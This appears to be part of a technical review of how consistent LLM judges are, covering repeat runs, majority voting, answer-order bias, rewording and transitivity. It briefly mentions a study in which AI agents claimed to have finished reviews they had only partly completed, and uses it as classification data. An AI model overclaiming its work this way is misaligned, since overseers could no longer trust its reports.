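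A tiny difference can grow if the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, since one changed word affects every word after it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts at a temperature of 0. On an identical rerun, 18% to 21% of the outcomes changed when GPT-4.1 reasoned first, depending on the instructions, compared with 2% to 7% when it gave only a verdict. Some of the verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole difference.

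### Designing a repeat test

A repeat test keeps the model version, the settings, the instructions, the arguments and their order the same, and records the verdict from each run. If a judge picks A with probability p and B otherwise, two independent runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 this is 32%, the same flip rate as for the judge without a lean in the swap test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* instead uses "flip rate" to mean the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, which would be 20% for this judge. We can call that the minority share.

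Most repeat tests use only a few runs, which can make a judge look steadier than it is. If a judge gives one of two verdicts with probability p = 0.8 on each run, three runs would all agree on about 52% of items (0.8³ + 0.2³), and those items would appear perfectly stable. The share would fall to 33% with five runs and 11% with ten.

An average flip rate also doesn't show whether the instability is spread evenly or concentrated in a few comparisons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare chat answers ten times each at a temperature of 0. On one benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. Its verdict never changed on 87.5% of the comparisons, while on the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time (0.125 × 0.40 = 0.05), which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

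Ayyagari recommends doing at least five runs and reporting separately how many items ever change and how often those items change. He also warns that a provider may return a stored answer to a repeated prompt instead of running the model again, which would make the judge look more consistent than it is.

### How often verdicts change

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on each of three benchmarks and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the runs. For the first benchmark in the table, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, and for the second, MT-Bench, they judged which of two chatbots gave better answers.

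| Judge | Alpha between runs, summaries | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version based on Qwen) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Qwen, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs of runs disagree. So if hardly any items received three different verdicts, two runs of Qwen disagreed, on average, on about 26% of items (38.7% × 2/3).

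Consistency also depended on the criterion. On the third benchmark, where judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, repeated ratings by DeepSeek and Qwen agreed well on coherence and factual consistency but very poorly on fluency. Their fluency ratings may be less stable, but alpha can also be low when nearly every text gets the same score, because it corrects for chance agreement. Reporting the distribution of scores with each alpha would help distinguish these explanations.

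*The Coin Flip Judge?* used more runs on fewer items. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers for each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at temperature 1. The average minority share was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each model had a minority share above 20% on eight tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. If we ignore ties, an average minority share of about 14% means that two runs on the same task disagreed between 14% and 24% of the time on average.

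One task had a minority share of 56%, which the paper describes as worse than a coin toss. The share can't exceed 50% with only two possible verdicts, so the runs must have been divided among A, B and "tie", with the most common verdict at 44%.

Some of this instability may come from the order of the answers, which varied between runs, rather than from chance. We can't tell how much, because the paper uses "response A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. At a temperature of 0, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

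The large test closest to argument rating used student essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Differences between identical runs made up 7.8% of the variance in scores. This is a standard deviation of 43 points on the exam's 0 to 1000 scale, so two runs would typically differ by about 50 points. The essays differed much more from each other, with a standard deviation of 117 points even among essays on the same topic. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. The two 2023 models tested by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues were also fairly repeatable on short arguments, with alphas of 0.73 or more.

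Two tests of newer models come from work on evaluating AI agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read reports by agents that had completed only part of a review, and classified each report as disclosing this, omitting it or claiming the review was finished. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), five OpenAI models had to find the step where an agent's work went wrong.

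| Judge | Task | Runs | Same verdict in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Compare chat answers | 3 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compare chat answers | 10 | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Compare chat answers | 10 | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Classify an agent's report | 8 | 91% |
| o3 | Find an agent's mistake | 3 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | Find an agent's mistake | 3 | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Find an agent's mistake | 3 | 75% |
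| GPT-6 Astra | Find an agent's mistake | 3 | 90% |

Only rows with the same task and number of runs are comparable, and even the two sets of chat answers came from different benchmarks. Consistency is harder to achieve when the task is to find a mistake, because there are many steps to choose from. Newer models appear more consistent in the last four rows, but those results are based on 20 items, and GPT-6 Luna, another recent model, was no more consistent than GPT-5.5.

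How much the instability matters depends on how the verdicts are used. In Yorke's experiment, rerunning the default prompt changed 21.2% of outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, 56 changes favoured one model and 49 favoured the other, so they nearly cancelled out. A developer comparing two systems over hundreds of arguments could tolerate this much noise, but a student whose essay gets a single score or a developer who uses individual verdicts as training labels could not.

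### Taking a majority vote

If the runs are independent and there are two possible verdicts, the binomial formula gives the probability that a majority of n runs, with n odd, picks the judge's usual verdict:

P = Σ (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2.

If a model gives its usual verdict with probability p = 0.8 on each of five independent runs, that verdict wins 3–2 with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205, 4–1 with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410, and 5–0 with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The total probability that the usual verdict wins the majority vote is therefore 0.94.

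| Probability of the usual verdict in one run | Two runs disagree | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs helps least when the judge is least stable. If a single run has a 60% chance of giving the judge's usual verdict, it takes about 65 runs for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time.

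This explains the results in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which drew smaller samples from its 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time on average, 3 runs reached about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. Tasks with a minority share below 10% needed only 3 runs to reach 95%, while the rest needed 15 to reach even 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. A fixed number of repeats therefore wastes runs on the easy items and is too small for the hard ones. A judge could instead run three times on every pair of arguments and do more runs only when the verdicts differ, although it would miss some unstable pairs that happened to get three matching verdicts.

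More runs may not be worthwhile for the closest items. If 50 runs split 26 to 24, the majority might easily reverse in another 50. Reporting a tie, or the split itself, would be more informative than reporting the majority.

A majority vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts minority verdicts as incorrect, but its experiment does not show that the majority was right. If a judge correctly prefers the supported library argument to the bare assertion in only 40% of runs, voting lowers its accuracy to 32% with five runs and 25% with eleven. Averaging ratings likewise reduces only the random part of a score. In Sunkavalli's data, averaging three runs would reduce that part from 43 points to 25.

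Voting improves accuracy if the judge is right more often than wrong on the items where its verdict varies. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this by comparing verdicts on the summaries with human labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Single run | Majority of 3 | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
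| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses, 0.2 to 0.7 points, were no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. A safer conclusion is that turning off sampling made the judges repeatable but not more accurate.

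### Self-consistency as a way to solve problems

The majority vote resembles self-consistency decoding, a well-known method that Google researchers introduced in 2022. A model works through a reasoning problem several times with sampling switched on, and the method selects the most common final answer. The name can be confusing because, in the evaluation of judges, "self-consistency" usually means how far a judge's repeated answers agree.

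The method suits problems with many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a sum right in 40% of runs and its mistakes are spread over six other numbers, each in 10% of runs. The right answer is the most common one, so with enough runs it will win the vote even though most runs are wrong. A judge choosing between two arguments has only one possible wrong answer. If it is right in 40% of runs, the other 60% all give the same wrong verdict, which wins the vote. Repetition is therefore less likely to correct a weak judge's errors in pairwise comparisons than a weak problem-solver's errors in sums.

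Voting over several explanations can still help a judge that usually reasons well but occasionally misreads an argument. For example, if the judge overlooks the lockers in the supported library argument in one run out of five, the other four runs would outvote the mistake. Voting can't help if the judge overlooks them every time.

### Close calls or a defective judge

When a judge changes its verdict on the same question, the two arguments may be nearly equal in quality, in which case the instability is a useful warning. The judge may also be missing a clear difference between them. How often the verdict changes isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

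Yorke's results seem at first to support close calls as the explanation for changed verdicts. For each pair of answers, a separate run measured the margin by which GPT-4.1 preferred one of them. On a rerun, 43.4% of outcomes changed where the margin was zero, compared with about 5% at the two widest margins. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in a specialised model that gives a probability that an answer meets a criterion. The model's verdict changed between runs only where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

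In both cases, though, the measure of closeness came from the judge. A judge that couldn't tell the supported argument from the bare assertion would also report a narrow margin and often give inconsistent verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* has the same problem, because it calls a task hard if the judges' verdicts on it varied. It also found that when the models scored the competing answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. That is consistent with answers of similar quality, but the average ratings were above 9, which left little room for a better answer to score higher.

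Agreement between judges is a partly independent measure of how close a case is. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine recent models on borderline cases in tasks such as judging whether a text was toxic, and then challenged their verdicts. Verdicts that varied between identical runs were more likely to change when challenged (an average correlation of 0.42 in magnitude). Disagreement among the nine models before any challenge was a better predictor, at 0.59. This suggests that some of the instability comes from the cases themselves, since one model's uncertainty about a case would otherwise be a poor guide to another's. But models trained on similar data could also share a weakness and find the same clear cases difficult.

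There is also strong evidence that consistency depends on the judge model. On the same 5,000 comparisons, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed 5.2% of the time and two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.13% of the time. The answers were equally close for both models, but part of the gap could come from stored verdicts, which Ayyagari didn't rule out. A more consistent judge isn't necessarily better at telling close answers apart, because it could settle every close call by the same arbitrary preference. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 was far more consistent when it gave only a verdict, but it also declared a tie on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%, which may partly explain the improvement.

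Unclear instructions sometimes make a judge's verdicts inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave differing verdicts on 69 of the 774 agents' reports, and 43 of these disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed to finish the review or merely failed to mention the gap. Defining these two categories more clearly might remove many of the disagreements without changing the judge. A prompt that doesn't explain the difference between "medium" and "high" sufficiency could cause similar disagreements.

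The best evidence would come from pairs of arguments whose difference in quality we know in advance. A researcher could start with the supported library argument and the bare assertion, then remove the supporting reasons one at a time. If the judge changes its verdict only on close calls, its flip rate should be near zero for the original pair and rise as the arguments become more alike. Frequent changes on the original pair would show a defect. Large human panels, like the one in the plastics study, offer another check. Changes mainly on pairs that divided the panel would suggest close calls, while changes on pairs where nearly everyone agreed would suggest a problem with the judge or its instructions.

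## Asking the same question in another form

A judge can give the same verdict every time it gets the same prompt but contradict itself when the question is asked in another form. Researchers test for this by swapping the order of two arguments, rewording the instructions, asking for ratings instead of a comparison, and checking whether separate comparisons are consistent with a single ranking.

### Rewording the instructions

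Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 880 items under two versions of the instructions. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The judges also saw the same version twice, which separates the effect of the wording from ordinary noise. The effect of rewording is

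(agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between repeats of one wording).

| Task | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better chat answer | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | −3.4 points |

Ratings suffered most. The extra room for disagreement on a five-point scale doesn't fully explain this, because coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced its scale to two values.

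Subtracting the noise can make a noisy judge look robust to rewording. On coherence, Llama 3.3 70B repeated 99.2% of its ratings but kept only 77.2% after rewording, a loss of 22 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept even fewer, 61.6%, but lost only 5.4 points because it repeated just 67.0% of its ratings without rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from each average any judge that repeated fewer than 90% of its verdicts on that task.

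*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on chat, question answering and summaries, using five wordings of the prompt. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 when the models received the same prompt five times and averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. No wording was consistently best. Human raters given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. However, Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings was only 0.63, and the two measures usually give similar values, so the human raters' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

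Like plain kappa, Fleiss' kappa ignores how far apart two ratings are, so a low value doesn't mean that the ranking of the judged systems changed, though in some settings rewording did reverse it. Repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of 0.39, so rewording changed the verdicts about as much as ordinary sampling does.

None of these texts were arguments. In the nearest test, from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B classified 299 conversations about opinions. It gave the same verdict on 92.0% of them after the researchers changed the output format and told it to reason first. They didn't rerun the original prompt for comparison, so the changed verdicts on the other 8% could be random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but that prompt also added step-by-step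 instructions.

### Ratings that contradict comparisons

If a judge rates the supported library argument 6 and the bare assertion 2, it should choose the supported argument in a direct comparison. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on chat answers. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the higher-rated answer also won the comparison 46% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge. When one model wrote all the answers, the higher-rated answer won only 20% to 42% of the time.

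Tied ratings probably account for much of the gap. In Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues' *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), four open models judged pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A judge that rates two answers equally and then picks one fails a strict consistency check, even though it has not exactly reversed itself.

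Some tied ratings conceal a preference. Suppose a judge gives one argument a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, and gives a second argument a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the averages are 5.4 and 4.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs of chat answers when GPT-4o was the judge and on 35% when Llama 3.1 8B was. In about 70% of those ties, the answer with the higher average was the one people preferred.

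Model judges seem to be more easily swayed by irrelevant features when they compare two answers than when they rate each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues had a model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it rated them separately.

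A judge that gives almost everything the same rating would also look robust in this test, so the researchers ran a second one. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with an assertive answer that broke some of them. When the assertive answer broke one or two instructions, its tone sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons but had little effect on ratings. The ratings therefore still reflected quality. But formatting is much easier to check than whether an argument's reasons are sufficient, so ratings may not have the same advantage over comparisons there.

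Whether comparing answers or rating them separately is more accurate depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched human preferences better with comparisons, while smaller models often did better with ratings. They suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to benefit from seeing both answers.

### A cycle of three arguments

If argument A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C, a property called transitivity. If C beats A instead, the verdicts form a cycle and no ranking fits them all. Yet a judge can produce a cycle by applying a sensible rule consistently. Suppose it scores three arguments about the library from 1 to 3 on each main dimension of quality.

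| Argument | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures: attendance numbers, but no reply to objections | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Story: a nurse who is only free on Sundays, and a reply to one objection | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reply: a dry answer to every objection, with some evidence | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the judge prefers whichever argument wins on more dimensions, the story beats the figures, the figures beat the reply, and the reply beats the story. If it goes by the dimension on which the two arguments differ most, all three verdicts reverse but still form a cycle. If it adds up the scores, all three arguments tie at 6.

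Whether the cycle is an error depends on what the model is asked to judge. If it is asked only about cogency, the correct order is figures, reply, story, so any cycle contains at least one mistake. If it is asked which argument is better overall, without being told how to weigh the dimensions, each verdict in the cycle is defensible, and the mistake is to treat the verdicts as if they came from a single scale. A developer who needs a ranking has to choose the weights or ask about one dimension at a time.

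Published rates of intransitivity are difficult to compare because they depend on which cases are counted. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three, but in 50% of cases where A has beaten B and B has beaten C. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when these models judged long answers to questions. It treats some sets of three as untestable, which affects the rate. Tripathi and colleagues report rates of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B on chat answers. Their definition appears to include cases where A and C tied.

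### Sage, a test without human labels

Feng and colleagues' full test, called Sage, measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are with each other, without asking people which answer is better. It has 650 questions from a benchmark and real conversations with chatbots, with six answers to each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set.

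The judge compares each of the 15 possible pairs in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. Sage then calculates two scores:

1. Instability is the flip rate when the answers swap places.
2. The violation count is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Violations, hard |
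|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

The violation count adds little to the instability measure. Every pair whose verdict changes with the order of the answers needs at least one correction, so the count must be at least 15 times the instability. On the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.54 for GPT-5-Chat, while the actual counts are 4.08 and 6.70. Nearly all the violations therefore come from the order of the answers. The small remainder may understate the number of cycles, because the calculation can settle each unstable pair in whichever direction best fits the ranking.

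The human figures don't show how consistent one person is. Twenty graduate students judged 50 questions, and different students saw the two orders of each pair. A change of verdict could therefore be a disagreement between two people. A fair comparison would use two different LLM judges, each seeing one order.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, and called this situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write a list of criteria once for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Instability fell by 16.1% and violations by 11.0%. This fits their explanation, but writing criteria might reduce both even if the criteria changed between pairs. They could have checked by having the judge write a new list for every pair.

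Five of six judges specially trained on human preferences were more stable than the models they were built from, by 21% to 35% on the hard set. The sixth was 10% less stable. The most stable of the six, at 44.0%, only matched GPT-5-Chat, which had no such training.

Panels of three different models were slightly more stable than their best member. A panel of weaker models cut instability from 13.3% to 11.6% on the easy set, but a panel of stronger ones cut it only from 25.0% to 24.5% on the hard set. Having copies of Qwen3-4B debate each other raised its instability from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. Debate appeared to help the larger Qwen3-30B on the same set, but that comparison started from an instability of 64.9%, while the main results give 41.3% for the same model.

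Rewording Sage's prompt made little difference to Qwen3-4B's scores. Its verdicts may still have changed, because a judge can be equally inconsistent under two prompts but on different pairs.

### Close calls in student essays

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested whether models' judgments of arguments are transitive. Six small or mid-sized models compared pairs of essays from a set of 200, in which tenth-grade students took a position on software that detects emotions from faces. The models judged each pair in both orders, and if the verdict changed with the order, it counted as a tie.

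There were no strict cycles. In most of the intransitive sets of three, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge that can only detect differences of at least 0.5 will produce this pattern for three essays that deserve 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8. Sage would count it as a violation, because in a ranking with ties, two answers that tie with a third must also tie with each other.

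| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Intransitive sets of three | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 29.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 13.8% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 79% | 15.6% | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% | 3.6% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 5.8% | 0.74 |

Gemma 3 4B was by far the least consistent, but its ranking of the essays was about as accurate as GPT-5.4-mini's. Most of the verdicts it changed were on close pairs, where an error hardly affects the ranking. Brocai and Becker conclude that researchers should judge consistency on pairs that people score far apart. Across both their datasets, consistency on those pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking.

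They also call intransitivity a weak guide to a judge's quality, but their evidence is thin. Intransitivity had a fairly strong correlation with accuracy (−0.61), but with only 12 data points it was not statistically significant. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between Sage's violation count and the share of individual verdicts that 13 models got wrong. Both results can be true, because unstable verdicts on close pairs add to the number of wrong verdicts but partly cancel out in a ranking.

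### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into a ranking, gives each argument one strength and treats contradictory verdicts as noise. Noise alone can produce many cycles. With the strengths of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the first argument beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 1/5. The chance of a cycle in this direction is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or about 9%. The chance of a cycle in the other direction is the same, at 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5. The two directions are always equally likely under this model.

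If a judge considers only one randomly chosen dimension in each run, each argument in the table (figures, story and reply) beats one rival in two runs out of three and loses to the other equally often. The cycle from story to figures to reply then has a probability of (2/3)³, or 30%, and the reverse cycle (1/3)³, or 4%. More runs would make the first cycle clearer rather than average it out.

The Bradley–Terry model would give all three arguments the same strength and predict an even chance for every pair, although every pair splits two to one. The ranking could also depend on which pairs the developer chose. If the developer compares the other two arguments only with the figures, the story comes first. If the common opponent is the story, the reply comes first, and if it is the reply, the figures do. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites a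 similar earlier finding on a chat benchmark, where the ranking of systems changed with the choice of common opponent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain real verdicts. They had seven open models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. If the choices came from one ranking with independent noise, and A beat B 70% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time, A would beat C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than a single ranking would allow, even when the prompt and item order stayed fixed.

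The researchers then fitted a mixture of rankings. In its basic form, it assumes that

P(i beats j) = Σ_k w_k × γ_ik / (γ_ik + γ_jk),

where w_k is the share of choices that follow ranking k, and γ_ik is the strength of item i in that ranking. Their version also allows for some purely random choices. To guard against overfitting, they tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, it predicted these at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the traffic dilemmas and half-lives.

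Chawla and colleagues compare a model with several rankings to a parliament whose members hold different values. The comparison suits some of the moral choices, but the same pattern appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city by population, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A city has only one population, so these rankings reflect confusion. A judge that seems to use several rankings of arguments could likewise be weighing different dimensions of quality or making recurring mistakes. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors shared by several comparisons could look like separate rankings.

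In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that a model's verdicts follow a single ranking, but their sampling undermines it. They had three small models compare pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency patients by priority. The share of cycles stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas a version of the Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced strengths predicts a steep fall. But the smaller sets were random samples from the full set, so the average share of cycles had to stay the same whatever lay behind the verdicts.

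Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs. A judge can return the same cycle every time, so repeating the comparisons can't replace a check for cycles.

A Bradley–Terry ranking can still be useful when its assumption fails. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that, for most judges, Bradley–Terry rankings of summaries matched human rankings better than simple averages of the judges' probabilities did, even though those probabilities were partly cyclic. Before relying on the fitted strengths, a developer can check whether they predict comparisons left out of the fitting and whether cycles mostly run in one direction. Ocampo and colleagues asked about each main dimension of argument quality separately, so their rankings are less prone to cycles than a ranking on overall quality would be. But each dimension has several sub-dimensions, which could produce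 cycles in the same way.

### What tests without labels can detect

If two wordings ask the same question and get different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and nobody has to decide which argument is better to know this. Feng and colleagues use the same reasoning to treat the violation count as a lower bound on a judge's errors. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to change 4.1 of 30 verdicts to be consistent, so at least 14% must be wrong. This bound holds only if the correct verdicts form a ranking, which they may not do when the question mixes several dimensions.

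The tests can't show which of two contradictory verdicts is wrong. Like repeat tests, they also miss consistent errors. A judge that always chose the longer argument would get perfect scores for rewording, order and transitivity.

Sage's scores track accuracy across its 13 models, but those models range from weak to very capable. Capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is less informative about two judges of similar ability. It was also measured on chat answers. Among the tests that changed only the form of the question, only the essay comparisons used arguments, and they covered order and transitivity on a single topic. Researchers would have to repeat the other tests on a collection such as the Webis corpus to find out how rewording affects ratings of cogency, or whether ratings and comparisons of arguments agree.

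## Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because the researcher needs only the judge, not a panel of people. But a repeat test doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose an argument deserves a score of s. In run r, a judge gives it

s + b + e_r,

where b is the judge's bias and e_r is a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If the errors in different runs are independent, the average of n runs has

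mean squared error = b² + σ²/n.

More runs shrink only the second term. The table compares a fairly consistent judge with a large bias to a less consistent judge with a small bias.

| Runs averaged | Bias 0.8, standard deviation 0.6 | Bias 0.2, standard deviation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76 | 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |

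Nine runs reduce the first judge's error only from 1.00 to 0.68, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.64. The second judge would do worse in a repeat test, but it is more accurate even on a single run. Majority votes have the same limit. *The Coin Flip Judge?* notes this for judges that prefer the first answer.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open models scored 300 GPT-2 answers on a scale of 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers.

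| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.04 | +9.54 |
| Average size of the error | 27.71 | 18.64 |
| Correlation with people's scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Llama was more consistent than Qwen, but its scores were further from people's. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would remove its average bias but wouldn't fix its ranking of the answers, because the bias also varies from one answer to another. The mean squared error is at least the square of the average error, 27.71² = 768, and the average bias accounts for 23.04² = 531 of that. That leaves at least 237, so the corrected scores would still have a typical error of at least 15 points. The same calculation gives at least 16 points for Qwen, so much of Qwen's apparent advantage could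 come from its smaller average bias.

The two models' scores also correlated more closely with each other (0.53) than with people's scores, which suggests that the models share some errors. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Ocampo and colleagues found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy on arguments. Olmo2-7B gave the same verdict in all three runs on all 13,952 Webis pairs, but it matched people's choices only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on the prompt. Random guessing matched 36%, and always answering "A" matched 47%. With worked examples, Llama 3.3 70B was just as repeatable and matched 53%. Perfect repetition is surprising at a temperature of 1, so the runs may not have been independent. They may have used the same random seed, for instance.

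### Repeatable verdicts that depend on order

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. The models judged chat answers and solutions to tasks such as coding and mathematics, not arguments. The table shows five of the 17 judges they tested for both repeatability and order. The labels in the JudgeBench benchmark record which answer is correct.

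| Judge | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Flip rate when the order changes, MT-Bench | Flip rate when the order changes, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, yet swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Chance can't explain this, because its verdicts hardly changed when the order stayed the same. On MT-Bench, swapping changed MiniMax's verdicts about as often as Qwen's, but more of MiniMax's changes could be noise.

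Norman and colleagues call a position bias severe if the first position's share of wins is more than 10 points from 50%. They report a severe bias for two judges with an alpha above 0.95, Qwen (19.2 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.5). These figures don't fit the flip rates. A pair with the same winner in both orders gives each position one win, so without ties only flipped pairs can move the share away from 50%, and by at most half the flip rate. For Qwen, that limit is 9.5 points, just below the threshold. The published figures may count ties as losses. The flip rates still show that a highly repeatable judge can depend heavily on order, although the other six judges with an alpha above 0.95 did not have a severe position bias.

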